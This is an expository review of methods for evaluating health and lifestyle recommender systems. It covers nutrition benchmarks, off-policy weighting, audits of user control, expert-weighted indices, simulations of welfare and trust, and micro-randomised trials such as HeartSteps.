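A fixed nutrition score rates a salty soup the same for everyone, although the soup is a worse choice for someone with high blood pressure. Zhang and colleagues (KDD 2025) therefore matched foods to people using NHANES, a US government survey that combines medical data with records of what people ate. They tagged both people and foods. For example, the tag "low sodium" applies to people with high blood pressure and to foods with at most 0.12 g of sodium per 100 g. Their H-Score is the percentage of recommended foods that share at least one tag with the user.

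| Model | Recall, main nutrients | H-Score, main nutrients | Recall, all nutrients | H-Score, all nutrients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 11.68 | 35.83 | 11.80 | 61.42 |
| SimGCL | 11.73 | 37.59 | 11.74 | 61.88 |
| MOPI-HFRS | 12.91 | 38.13 | 12.22 | 63.07 |

All figures are percentages for lists of 20 foods. The new system beat ten others on both recall and H-Score, so recommending healthier foods did not make it less accurate overall. Its H-Score lead over SimGCL was only about half a point on the main nutrients, with a standard deviation of one point between runs. In the version with all nutrients, adding the Pareto step raised the H-Score from 60.14 to 63.07 but slightly lowered recall, from 12.46 to 12.22.

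The H-Score is lenient because a food needs to share only one tag with the user to count as healthy, even if it is wrong for them in other ways. Every model scored over 20 points higher when the benchmark covered 16 nutrients instead of 7, probably because more tags make a match more likely. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a food that is low in calories but high in sodium, for a user who needs to limit both. They call this food unhealthy, but the H-Score would count it as healthy. The score would have been better if it had used the stricter rule they apply during training, under which a food is healthy only if its matching tags outnumber its conflicting ones.

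*UMAMI* (Thapaliya, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two goals more clearly. This November 2026 benchmark links food photographs to nutrient records and NHANES data. In its recommendation task, a system receives a person's health conditions, nutrient limits and record of one day's eating, along with eight food pictures. Four of the foods meet the limits, and two of those four also belong to categories that the person ate on a second recorded day. The system must choose two foods, and it succeeds fully only if it picks those two.

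| System, over 406 requests | Both foods meet the limits | Both also match later eating |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 21.4% | 3.6% |
| Best model shown the pictures directly | 32.8% | 5.7% |
| Nutrient filter, then random order | 55.9% | 9.5% |
| Nutrient filter, then most popular first | 62.7% | 11.9% |
| Nutrient filter, then MOPI-HFRS | 62.3% | 11.7% |
| Nutrient filter, then SGL | 57.6% | 13.2% |

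SGL, a general-purpose recommender, met the limits less often than MOPI-HFRS but fully succeeded slightly more often. SGL had been among the weakest of the eleven models in the earlier benchmark, so a system's rank depends heavily on how researchers turn the same survey into a test. MOPI-HFRS also personalised less. When two people had the same limits but different eating histories, it chose the same foods for both in 67.5% of cases. None of the systems did well, and sorting by popularity did about as well as the specialised health recommender. The models that worked directly from pictures were small, with at most about nine billion parameters, so their scores don't show how well the best current systems would do.

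A food substitution task shows why a metric should cover more than one nutrient. The replacement food had to cut a target nutrient by at least 20% without raising any other restricted nutrient by more than 25%. Even when one language model was told which food it was replacing, 909 of its 1,032 selections achieved the cut but only 419 met the condition on other nutrients. A metric covering only the target nutrient, such as salt, would have given the model a high score.

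Thapaliya and colleagues state that their benchmark does not measure clinical suitability or health outcomes. Even its measure of preference is rough, because people who did not eat fish on the second day may still like fish. *FAM-Bench* (2026) instead uses rules that list suitable and unsuitable foods for each health condition it covers. The lists draw on nutritionists' notes and guidance from bodies such as the American Heart Association. A model that does well on it follows current advice, but how much its users would benefit also depends on whether they follow its recommendations.

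*An LLM-RAG Approach for Healthy Eating Index-Informed Personalized Food Recommendations* (2026) makes the assumption about users explicit. It calculates each person's score on the Healthy Eating Index, a US measure of diet quality, from what they reported eating, then recalculates it as if they had accepted every suggested change. The system's score is the difference between the two. This sets the share of suggestions that people follow to 100% in the earlier formula for total effect. The result is best read as an upper limit, because people may soon abandon a plan that replaces all their favourite dishes, even if its calculated improvement is large.

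Diabetes recommenders can be scored on time in target range, the share of glucose readings within set limits, often 70 to 180 mg/dL. This score reflects health more directly because it comes from the body. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 a day, so 202 readings in range would be about 70%. The readings outside the range matter too, because low glucose can quickly become an emergency. Sun and colleagues cite a study by Torrent-Fontbona and Lopez that measured improvement in time in range achieved by reducing the time spent too low. But past readings reflect the insulin and meals that patients had at the time, so they do not directly show what would have happened under a different recommender.

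### Estimating a new system from an old log

Statisticians can sometimes answer that question with inverse-probability weighting. The method needs a log in which the old system chose suggestions partly at random and recorded the probability of each choice. Evaluators then give more weight to the suggestions that the new system would make more often, and less weight to those it would make less often. If $a_i$ is the suggestion in row $i$, $x_i$ is what the system knew about the user and $r_i$ is the result, the estimated average result of the new system is

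$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i .$$

Suppose an old coach suggested a run 75% of the time and a walk 25% of the time, while a new one would do the reverse. The log has four rows, and the result is 1 if the user did the suggested activity.

| Suggestion | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Done? | Weight × result |
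|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Run | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Run | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Users followed half of the old coach's suggestions. The estimate for the new coach is 3.33/4, or 83%. Nearly all of this comes from the last row, and if that person had stayed at home, the estimate would have been 8%. Real evaluations use far more rows, but the estimate still depends heavily on a few of them whenever the new system favours suggestions that the old one rarely made. If the old system never suggested swimming, its log contains no evidence of how people would respond to that suggestion. If it always made the suggestion with the highest predicted score, the log lacks the randomness this method needs.

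The 83% is also only an estimate of how many people would do the activity. The weights correct for which suggestions people received, but the method can estimate injuries, blood pressure or mood only if the log records them. For example, if the log showed that the user who went running in the first row strained a calf, the estimated injury rate would be 25% for the old coach and 0.33/4, or about 8%, for the new one.

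Harm that builds up over time is harder to estimate, because the evaluator has to weight whole sequences of suggestions, and the weights for each suggestion multiply. In this example, a user who received ten suggestions to walk in a row would have a weight of $3^{10}$, or 59,049, and a handful of such users could determine the result. Injured users may also stop wearing the device, and the log would then lack later data on the people the evaluator most needs to follow.

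NHANES, the source of the food benchmarks above, cannot be used for this kind of estimate. It records what people ate without any recommender, so there are no suggestions to reweight.

### Computing user control from the model

An auditor with access to a recommender can also test how it would respond if users behaved differently. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to measure user agency, meaning a person's power over their own recommendations. Its first measure, reachability, is how likely it is that a user could make the system recommend a particular item by changing their own ratings. Its second, stability, is how little another user can alter that person's recommendations.

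Let $A_{i,t+k}$ be what user $i$ is recommended after $k$ more steps, and let $f$ be a plan for how to rate each item that comes up until then. The reachability of item $j$ is the highest probability that any plan can achieve:

$$\text{Reach}_k(i,j) = \max_f \; E\big[P\big(A_{i,t+k} = j \mid do(O_i = f)\big)\big].$$

The term $do(O_i = f)$ means that the auditor sets the user's ratings according to the plan instead of observing what they would normally be. The expectation averages over the items that may come up along the way. For stability, the auditor changes the ratings of a second user, $i_2$, and measures the distance $d$ between the first user's recommendations with and without the change:

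$$\text{Instability}_k(i_1,i_2) = \max_f \; E\big[d\big(P(A_{i_1,t+k} \mid do(O_{i_2} = f)),\; P(A_{i_1,t+k})\big)\big].$$

An auditor can also calculate both measures retrospectively, by editing old ratings and recalculating today's recommendations. This helps to explain why a user's list is narrow. Suppose a runner only ever gets interval sessions. If different ratings last month would have brought easy runs, the runner's own ratings are at least part of the reason. If no change to the ratings would have made a difference, the system has given the runner no control over the recommendations.

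Sharma and colleagues tested the measures on about a million film ratings by 6,040 people. They compared matrix factorisation, which represents each user and film as a list of numbers and multiplies these lists to predict ratings, with a recurrent recommender network, which processes each user's history in order. They also varied how random the recommendations were.

| Change | Reachability | Stability |
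|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation instead of the recurrent network | higher | lower |
| Ratings changed over five steps instead of one | higher | lower |
| Less random recommendations | higher, measured as lift | higher |

With matrix factorisation, most pairs of users had an instability close to 0 or 1, so one user could usually change another's recommendations either hardly at all or almost completely. Very active users had more influence than moderately active ones, with an average instability of 0.30 compared with 0.19.

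The paper is inconsistent about randomness. In its experiments, gains in reachability are larger when recommendations are less random, but its stated conclusion is the opposite. This may be partly due to the use of "lift", which is the probability of getting an item after the best change of ratings divided by the probability before it. For example, the device used by Carl, the invented cyclist with the injured knee, might choose between a hilly ride and an indoor one. It picks each with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta s}$, where $s$ is the predicted rating and a higher $\beta$ means less randomness. The indoor ride's predicted rating is initially 2 points lower, but Carl can reduce the gap to half a point by changing his ratings.

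| $\beta$ | Chance of indoor ride before | Chance after | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17% | 40% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.005% | 7.6% | about 1,700 |

The less random device has a much greater lift, but Carl would still get the hilly ride more than nine times out of ten. An auditor who wants to know whether Carl can get suitable advice should report the final probability as well as the lift.

Reachability may not feel like control to Carl, because it is the best result an optimisation program can find, and he does not know which ratings would produce it. The best plan might require him to give low ratings to rides he enjoyed, or to keep up a pattern for five rounds before anything changes. With a wearable, his workouts may serve as the ratings, so he might have to skip or complete several sessions just to tell the system what he wants. An "I'm injured" button could give him less reachability across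 the catalogue but far more control over what matters to him.

High reachability is not always desirable in a health system, because a user who can steer a coaching system towards any plan can steer it towards a starvation diet. The only test so far used films, so nobody has shown how the measures behave with meals or workouts. The calculations also update only part of the model after each rating, because retraining the whole system every time would take too long. They update only the user's numbers when measuring reachability, and only the films' numbers when measuring stability.

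Outside auditors without access to a model's internals have to try many inputs and compare the outputs. In the film experiments, this method worked as well as full access for measuring stability, but it found smaller gains in reachability, so an outside audit could underestimate how much control users have over their recommendations.

### Weights from an expert panel

Nutrition scores and audits can't determine how much safety should count against, for example, cost. Sun and colleagues tried to settle such questions by consensus in a 2025 Delphi study. They drew up 16 indicators from 77 earlier studies and emailed them to 18 experts, who rated each one's importance from 1 to 5 and suggested changes. Sixteen experts answered a second round. To stay on the list, an indicator needed an average above 4, limited disagreement, and the top rating from more than a fifth of the panel. The final index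 has 18 indicators in five dimensions.

Some of the experts then compared indicators two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important), and a standard calculation turned these comparisons into weights. An indicator's overall weight is its weight within its dimension multiplied by the dimension's weight. For instance, clinical safety has a weight of 0.466 within the safety dimension, which has a weight of 0.289, so the overall weight of clinical safety is 0.466 × 0.289 = 0.135.

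The index has no rules for scoring a system, so the example below assumes marks out of 10. System A is an accurate and effective coach that pushes people hard, and system B is more cautious.

| Dimension | Weight | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.289 | 4 | 9 |
| Social appropriateness | 0.251 | 6 | 8 |
| Effectiveness | 0.193 | 8 | 5 |
| Performance | 0.136 | 9 | 5 |
| Economy | 0.132 | 8 | 6 |
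| Weighted total | | 6.49 | 7.05 |
| Plain average | | 7.0 | 6.6 |

With equal weights, A would score higher, but B leads because the experts gave safety more weight. That is reasonable, but a weighted sum also lets high scores in some dimensions offset a low score in any other. A third system with 0 for safety and 10 in every other dimension would score 7.12, higher than both A and B. Anyone using the index to approve products would also need to set a minimum safety score.

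The experts also agreed less than the precise weights suggest. Kendall's W measures how similarly people rank a set of items, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. In the second round it was 0.360 for the five dimensions and 0.236 for the indicators. The figure for the indicators had been 0.282 in the first round, so agreement fell after the experts had seen each other's answers. Sun and colleagues describe the consensus as high, and the experts did agree that every indicator on the final list was important, with average ratings of at least 4.25 out of 5. But there was little agreement on the indicators' relative importance, which the weights depend on.

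Within each of the five dimensions, the weights also rise in exactly the order in which the paper lists the indicators. Under performance, for example, accuracy comes first and has the smallest weight, while response efficiency comes last and has the largest. If order and importance were unrelated, this would happen in all five dimensions about once in 1.2 million cases. The paper does not mention this pattern. The order of the questions may have influenced the experts, or the pattern may come from the way the team processed their answers. Either way, small differences between indicators should not be taken seriously, including the higher weight for feasibility (0.072) than for health outcomes (0.065).

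The choice and grouping of indicators also affect which systems score well on the index. It lists user trust under performance, next to robustness and response speed, as if trust were a technical property that should be as high as possible. By that logic, a system that gave poor advice would score better if its users believed it. More than half of the weight for safety goes to technical safety rather than clinical safety. The team merged quality of life, originally a separate indicator, into health outcomes after the first round, and no indicator explicitly covers user agency. Sun and colleagues have not yet tried the index on a deployed system, but they plan to do so and to work out how to measure each indicator.

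### QUORUM: separate questions for users, experts and developers

The QUORUM framework, described in *COACH meets QUORUM* (Ng, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), puts different questions to users, medical experts and developers, and reports their answers separately instead of combining them into one score. Because it surveys users, it is not strictly an evaluation without them, but it is a useful comparison because the team applied it to a working product. Healthy Chronos is a Dutch diary app for people living with the effects of cancer. The app uses a language model to read a user's records of sleep, mood and activities and give lifestyle advice based on a cancer information website.

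| Group | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 users | Does the advice fit my situation? | 3.90 out of 5 |
| 19 users | Will I follow the tips? | 3.90 out of 5 |
| 19 users | Is the tone right? | 4.32 out of 5 |
| 6 experts | Is the medical context correct? | 4.02 out of 5 |
| 6 experts | Is the tone right? | 3.73 out of 5 |
| 2 developers | Do claims about the user match the data? | 79% of 66 claims |
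| 2 developers | Is the advice missing from the source website? | 22% of 31 statements |

About one in five claims about users' own lives did not match their diaries, yet users and experts were largely satisfied, so averaging the separate results would hide the problem. The experts could not have noticed these errors because privacy rules kept them from seeing the diaries. Users could have, but Ng and colleagues suggest that people may not check a statement that fits what they already believe. Advice that did not appear on the website was less worrying, because about half of it consisted of obvious additions, such as naming nuts and yoghurt as examples of protein-rich food, and the developers found nothing harmful in it.

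Expert ratings varied here too. Agreement was moderate on correctness (0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but poor on tone (0.15). Individual experts' average marks for correctness ranged from 2.75 to 4.88, so a company that consulted only one expert could have received a mark at either end of that range. The study was also small, all 19 users judged an answer to the same general question, and three of the eight authors work for the company behind the app.

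The users' comments revealed a problem that expert ratings and fact-checks would have missed. The app advised one person to seek support from friends and family, but this person found social contact exhausting and worried about being a burden. The advice was medically sensible and probably consistent with the source website, but wrong for this person. The study did not track what users did afterwards, so the score of 3.90 for following the tips measures intention.

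## Simulations that score recommendations by their consequences

Recorded data rarely show how the same person would have fared with different advice, or with none. In a simulation, equations represent the users, so researchers can run one simulated person through the same evening with and without a recommendation and compare the outcomes. They can also let today's advice change how that person responds tomorrow. The results depend on the researchers' assumptions about what benefits people, what harms them and when people follow advice.

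### Benefit minus travel cost

In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe score a suggested outing by what the user gets from it minus what it costs to get there. The net utility of activity $k$ for person $i$ is

$$U_{ik} = V_{ik} - C_{ik} + \epsilon_{ik},$$

where $V$ is the benefit, $C$ is the time and money spent on the trip, and $\epsilon$ is random variation. A popular restaurant across town may have a high $V$ and still leave someone wishing they had gone to the café nearby. Ordinary recommenders estimate something close to $V$ and largely ignore $C$.

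The paper turns this score into two rules for when to recommend. Under the probability rule, the system suggests an outing only if the chance that it leaves the user no worse off than not going reaches a threshold $\alpha$. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the condition is

$$\Pr(U_{ik} \ge 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{V_{ik} - C_{ik}}{\sigma}\right) \ge \alpha,$$

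where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose an outing has a benefit of 5 and a cost of 4, and $\sigma$ is 2. The probability is $\Phi(0.5)$, or 0.69, so with a threshold of 0.8 the system abstains, meaning that it makes no recommendation. A nearer option with a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1.5 has a probability of $\Phi(1.25)$, or 0.89, and the system recommends it. A recommender that ranked by benefit alone would have put the distant outing first. The rule therefore often replaces a suggestion instead of silencing the system.

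In the simulation, $\sigma$ depends only on how many outings the user has rated. If the estimated net benefit is 0.5, the probability is 69% after one rating and 99% after 25. Caution with new users makes sense, but a long history doesn't keep the estimate accurate when a person's circumstances change. Carl, the invented cyclist, had months of past rides when he hurt his knee, so this formula would have assigned the highest confidence to his device's estimate on the day it was wrong.

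The regret rule compares an outing with the alternatives. The system recommends it only if its expected regret is below a set tolerance, where regret is

$$R_{ik} = \max_{j} U_{ij} - U_{ik}.$$

The paper describes comparing a recommendation with what the user would have chosen alone, but its formula uses the best of all available options, including ones the user would never have found. Suppose the system suggests an outing worth 2.5, the user would have picked one worth 1, and the best in the city is worth 4. The suggestion improves on the user's own choice by 1.5, but the formula also gives it a regret of 1.5, so a tolerance of 1 would block it. Blocking it helps the user only if the system has the better outing on its list.

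### Results for simulated travellers

Uğurel and Yabe tested the rules on 250 simulated people in a grid-shaped city. Each person has an income, a personality and a way of making decisions. They commute by car and then choose a leisure activity, such as a meal, a gym or a park. The recommenders imitate Google Maps and popularity-based booking sites. They learn from users' feedback for 59 days, and the researchers measure the results on day 60 and average them over five runs.

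| Policy | Mean net utility | Trips with negative utility | People worse off than without a recommender | Recommendation withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | – | 100% |
| Ordinary recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% | 33.2% |
| Probability rule, threshold 0.3 | 0.214 | 25.6% | 31.4% | 56.3% |
| Probability rule, threshold 0.6 | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% | 62.0% |
| Regret rule | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% | 45.4% |
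| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% | 40.9% |

The ordinary recommender left almost as many people worse off (39.7%) as better off (43.8%). Its average gain over no recommender, 0.037, was smaller than the variation between its runs. Both rules more than doubled its mean utility, but the differences between them were too small to say which is better.

The paper's text describes larger improvements than its tables show. According to the text, the rules closed about two-thirds of the gap between the ordinary recommender and perfect knowledge, but in the tables even the regret rule closed only 53%. The reported fall of roughly 30% in the share of people harmed is also too large, since a drop from 39.7% to 31.3% is 21%.

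A system with perfect knowledge of people's preferences still left more than a quarter of them worse off, partly because it ignored traffic and what they would have done on their own. Evaluators who count the people left worse off should not expect any real system to bring that number to zero.

A mild filter produced most of the improvement. The probability rule's threshold of 0.3 admits outings that the system itself estimates are more likely than not to disappoint. The best tolerance for the regret rule was also loose, at the 95th percentile of the regret that occurred under ordinary recommendation. Stricter settings sent people back to their own choices, which were worse on average, and at thresholds of 0.9 and above the probability rule withheld every recommendation. Uğurel and Yabe offer a proof that there is a single best threshold, but their simulation has two peaks, at 0.3 and 0.6.

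The abstention figures are harder to interpret. The ordinary recommender has no filter but still withheld a third of its recommendations, so the rules can explain only some of the abstentions by the recommenders that use them. The regret formula, as printed, also gives the best candidate a regret of zero, so at least one option should always pass.

The researchers also varied 35 settings one at a time, and the policies ranked in the same order in 34 cases. The exception was doubling the system's uncertainty, which moved the regret rule below the ordinary recommender. These checks are useful, but they all kept the same definition of what is good for a traveller.

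That definition would need the most work in a health app. The model treats a gym session as an evening out with no effect on the body. In a health version, $C$ would have to cover effort, soreness, lost sleep, the pleasure of foods given up, and the risk of injury. Drivers know roughly how long a trip takes, but the strain of an interval session depends on earlier sessions and may not appear for weeks. The zero point would also have to change. It is staying at home in the travel model, but staying at home harms the health of someone who sits all day, so a fair rule would compare a walk with another evening on the sofa.

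### When the system should say nothing

A recommender that uses an ordinary ranking will normally suggest something, because the ranking always has a top item. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the option of recommending nothing to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer and are penalized for both errors and refusals.

The same reasoning applies to the two invented workout recommenders discussed earlier, where a safe session scored 1 and an injury scored −30. With those values, a recommender should not suggest a session once the risk of injury exceeds 1 in 31, or about 3.2%. Recommender A injured 5% of the users who followed it, so its sessions should not have been recommended, while B's injury rate of 1% was low enough to justify recommending its sessions. At a threshold of 0.9, the probability rule would approve both, since 95% of A's sessions and 99% of B's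 went well, because it counts how often injuries happen but ignores how severe they are. The normal formula would reject both, because it puts the probability of a good outcome at 47% for A and 59% for B. These estimates are wrong because a bell curve describes rare, severe injuries poorly.

*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) limits harm differently, by using people's reports of unwanted content to keep such content below a chosen share of their recommendations. The method has a statistical guarantee and worked on recorded data. It could keep a diet app from repeating suggestions that a user has rejected. But it depends on users reporting the problem, and someone who strains a calf may never connect the injury with an exercise app's recommendations.

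Withholding advice may also change how people treat later advice. The travel simulation doesn't model this. In it, each of the first five recommendations a person accepts makes them slightly more likely to accept another, whether or not the outing went well. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested the effect on 455 real people, who made eight personal-finance decisions with an AI adviser. One group learned that the adviser would speak only when its input was likely to help, and the adviser then withheld advice from them on two randomly chosen decisions. Both groups received advice on the same terms for the last two decisions.

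Among the quarter of participants who rated their own financial skill highest, those in the abstention group accepted 53.3% of this later advice, compared with 38.2% in the group that always got advice. Among everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both times the abstention group got no advice, the comparison group was told to pick a different option that was no better than the other good one, so some of the gap may reflect annoyance with that advice rather than a liking for abstention. If exercise advice works the same way, abstaining would make confident athletes more likely to accept a coach's later advice, but might make beginners, who probably need it more, less likely to accept it.

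### Construction workers whose health and trust change together

Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace*, model a system that tells workers when to take a break, for example to drink water or sit in the shade. At each step, which might be an hour, a worker has a health loss $D$ between 0 (full health) and 1, and a level of trust $T$ between 0 and 1. When the system recommends a break, the worker takes it with probability $T$, so trust and reliance are the same thing in this model.

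A break shrinks the health loss by 30%, and an hour without one increases it by 20%, up to the maximum of 1:

$$D_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 0.7\,D_t & \text{if the worker takes a recommended break,} \\ 1.2\,D_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Trust then moves up or down by a fixed step $\delta_T$. The direction depends on whether the new health loss reaches a level $\delta_H$, which differs between workers:

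$$T_{t+1} = \begin{cases} T_t + \delta_T & \text{if the system spoke and } D_{t+1} \ge \delta_H, \text{ or was silent and } D_{t+1} < \delta_H, \\ T_t - \delta_T & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

again within the limits of 0 and 1. Take a worker with a health loss of 0.2, trust of 0.5, $\delta_H = 0.2$ and $\delta_T = 0.1$:

| What happens | New health loss | New trust |
|---|---|---|
| System recommends a break, worker takes it | 0.14 | 0.4 |
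| System recommends a break, worker ignores it | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| System stays silent | 0.24 | 0.4 |

The worker who takes the break ends up healthiest but trusts the system less, as if the warning had been needless, while the one who ignores the warning gets worse and trusts the system more. People sometimes reason like this, since someone who rests and feels fine cannot see the exhaustion they avoided, but the model allows no other reaction. It also always raises and lowers trust by equal steps. When Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, gave people feedback on their answers in a memory task, wrong advice lowered trust more than correct advice raised it.

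The rule also rewards late warnings. If the system waits until this worker's health loss is 0.29, the loss stays just above 0.2 even if the worker takes the break, and trust rises. A planner whose objective includes future compliance therefore has an incentive to let workers' health get worse before warning them. For a worker with $\delta_H = 0.8$, trust rises if the system gives no warning while health loss climbs from 0.2 to 0.24, and any warning at that stage reduces trust whether or not the worker follows it.

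The health equation also has problems. Simulated workers rest only when the system recommends it, so the system gets credit for every break, including those a real worker would have taken anyway. Without advice, health loss is multiplied by 1.2 each hour, so a loss of 0.2 reaches the maximum in nine hours, but a worker who starts with zero loss never tires.

### Looking two steps ahead or further

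Mollabagher and colleagues score a policy by adding up health loss and lost work. In their main experiment, each hour adds a penalty of half the worker's health loss, and each break adds 0.1 for lost productivity. At a health loss of 0.2, a break reduces the health penalty by only 0.05 in the first hour, less than the 0.1 it adds. But the benefit grows because untreated health loss compounds. With later hours discounted by 5% each, the total reduction is 0.107 after two hours and 0.172 after three, leaving aside any effect on trust or later advice. Whether the system recommends a break can therefore depend on how many hours ahead it plans.

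The researchers compared a planner that considers two steps at a time with reinforcement learning over episodes of 30 steps. They trained a separate policy for each of 121 types of worker. Starting from a health loss of 0.2 and trust of 0.5, the two approaches gave nearly opposite advice:

| Type of worker | Two-step planner | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Small $\delta_H$ or small $\delta_T$ | Stays silent | Recommends often, at low health loss |
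| Large $\delta_H$ and large $\delta_T$ | Always recommends | Recommends less often, at higher health loss |

Reinforcement learning scored better for most types, including when the researchers retrained it with two other random seeds and started from three other combinations of health and trust. The two-step planner was sometimes as good or better. The paper is unclear about who gains most from learning. According to its introduction, it is workers with high trust sensitivity (a large $\delta_T$, meaning their trust moves in large steps), but in its results the difference is smallest where both $\delta_T$ and $\delta_H$ are large. These could both be true if the workers who gain most have a large $\delta_T$ and a low $\delta_H$.

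For the worker in the example above, the two-step planner made no recommendations at first. Trust and health both fell until the loss was large enough for the planner to start making them, and then recovered. The policy learned by reinforcement learning recommended breaks from the start, and trust grew slowly. When the researchers doubled $\delta_T$, the learned policy did worse than the planner on both trust and health in the early steps but overtook it later, so a short trial would have favored the wrong system.

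That is a strength of simulation, since no employer could run the same worker through the same month twice. But the finding depends on the trust rule being realistic. The learned policy is cautious with workers who have a large $\delta_H$ at least partly because the rule makes them resent early warnings, and nobody has shown that many such workers exist.

### Simulated users compared with real ones

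Neither paper tests its model on people. Uğurel and Yabe acknowledge that they have not validated their travellers' preferences against individual behaviour, and Mollabagher and colleagues leave a laboratory test with construction workers to future work. Other researchers have tied simulated users more closely to real ones, with mixed results.

Language models are appealing as simulated users because they can imitate a person's reactions without a hand-written equation. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) places such users in a realistic daily routine and compares their behaviour with past A/B tests of food recommendations. It reports a closer match to human preferences, but those tests measure engagement, so a good match would be little evidence of effects on health. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tests whether four language models can predict which parts of personalised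 research reports real users would dislike. They do no better than always guessing the most common answer.

A safer approach is to estimate the equations from a trial. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, using data from 16 people who each hour at work randomly received a prompt to stand, a prompt to take a short walk, or no prompt. In the fitted model, receiving a prompt tended to make people less willing to respond later, while acting on one tended to make them more willing. This is nearly the opposite of the construction model, in which following good advice can reduce later compliance.

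The estimates are uncertain because there were so few participants, and Pulick and colleagues stress that they did not use the data to check their model's structure against alternatives. They then simulated 100 patients and added a motivational message that the trial did not include. Simple rules that ignored the future worked very well for some patients, often 30–40% of them, but planning ahead greatly reduced losses for the patients who did worst under those rules.

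Simulation can also help researchers interpret a completed trial. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, an app that learned when to send toothbrushing prompts to 79 dental patients. After the trial, the team built a simulator from the 72 usable records and reran the trial 500 times with prompts set to have no effect in a given situation. In the real trial, the algorithm seemed to have learned that morning prompts helped people who had brushed poorly, had received many prompts and had not opened the app the day before. The same pattern appeared in the simulations without any effect, so it was probably due to chance. Two other patterns passed this check. The method requires a reasonable model of how people's brushing varies, but not a theory of what is good for them.

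The most relevant example for exercise advice is ADAPT, which sends activity suggestions to cardiac rehabilitation patients and aims to improve how they feel about being active. In *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) built its simulator from data on 28 participants in an earlier trial. In the simulator, a suggestion may encourage someone to walk, but too many can make the app seem less useful and weaken later effects. For the average participant, 90–98% of the real measurements, depending on the type, fell within the simulator's 95% ranges. This is reassuring, but the team had fitted the simulator to the same people, and wide ranges can contain most measurements even when the predictions are imprecise.

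In simulated trials lasting 36 weeks, giving more weight to later weeks improved the results, as in the construction model. But only one of the five learning algorithms the team compared beat a system that decided by coin toss whether to send each suggestion, and its advantage was small unless the researchers made the effect of suggestions stronger than the data implied. Using an algorithm to time suggestions may therefore often add little over sending them at random about half the time.

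Liu and colleagues planned to start the real trial in autumn 2026, with about 75 people using the system and a similar number without it. Comparing the two groups will test ADAPT as a whole, but not whether learned timing works better than deciding by coin toss. Whenever a suggestion is possible, the system will send one with a probability between 10% and 90%, so the researchers can also estimate the effects of individual suggestions.

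## Trials that randomise each recommendation

Randomising each suggestion, as planned for ADAPT, gives researchers evidence from real people about what a recommendation causes. In a micro-randomised trial, an app randomly decides whether to make a suggestion, often hundreds of times for each participant. Researchers then compare what people do after a suggestion with what they do at similar moments without one. This can show whether a suggestion changes behaviour over the next half hour or day, and in what circumstances, but not whether the app as a whole improves health.

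### From decision point to estimated effect

Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, explain the design using HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk. In its first trial, HeartSteps V1, participants chose five daily decision points, or moments when a message might be useful. These fell around the morning commute, lunch, mid-afternoon and the evening commute, and after dinner, because earlier data showed that employed people's step counts varied most at those times.

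At each decision point, the app first checked whether the participant was available. It sent nothing to people who seemed to be driving, were already walking, or had switched notifications off. For everyone else, it randomly suggested a walk of two to five minutes (30% chance), suggested a minute or two of movement to break up sitting (30%), or sent nothing (40%).

A wristband then counted steps over the next 30 minutes. This count was the proximal outcome, an effect measured soon after one recommendation. The team thought that 5 or 15 minutes would give people too little time to act, while over an hour other movement would make the effect of a two-minute walk hard to detect. The distal outcome, the lasting result the app was meant to produce, was long-term physical activity.

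Let $Y_j(1)$ be the number of steps a person would take after decision point $j$ with a suggestion, $Y_j(0)$ the number without one, and $I_j = 1$ mean that the person is available. The effect is

$$\text{effect}_j = E[\,Y_j(1) - Y_j(0) \mid I_j = 1\,].$$

Suppose a trial has recorded ten decision points:

| Situation | Steps in the next 30 minutes | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Available, suggestion sent | 400, 250, 100, 350, 300 | 280 |
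| Available, nothing sent | 200, 250, 180 | 210 |
| Unavailable | 20 (driving), 900 (already walking) | not used |

The estimated effect is 280 − 210, or 70 steps. If the researchers had counted the two unavailable moments as "nothing sent", the mean without a suggestion would have been 310, and suggestions would have appeared to reduce walking by 30 steps. Subtracting the means works here because the chance of a suggestion is the same at every moment. If an app sends more suggestions on quiet days, researchers have to weight the moments using the probability of a suggestion at each one, as in the earlier example of the old coach's log.

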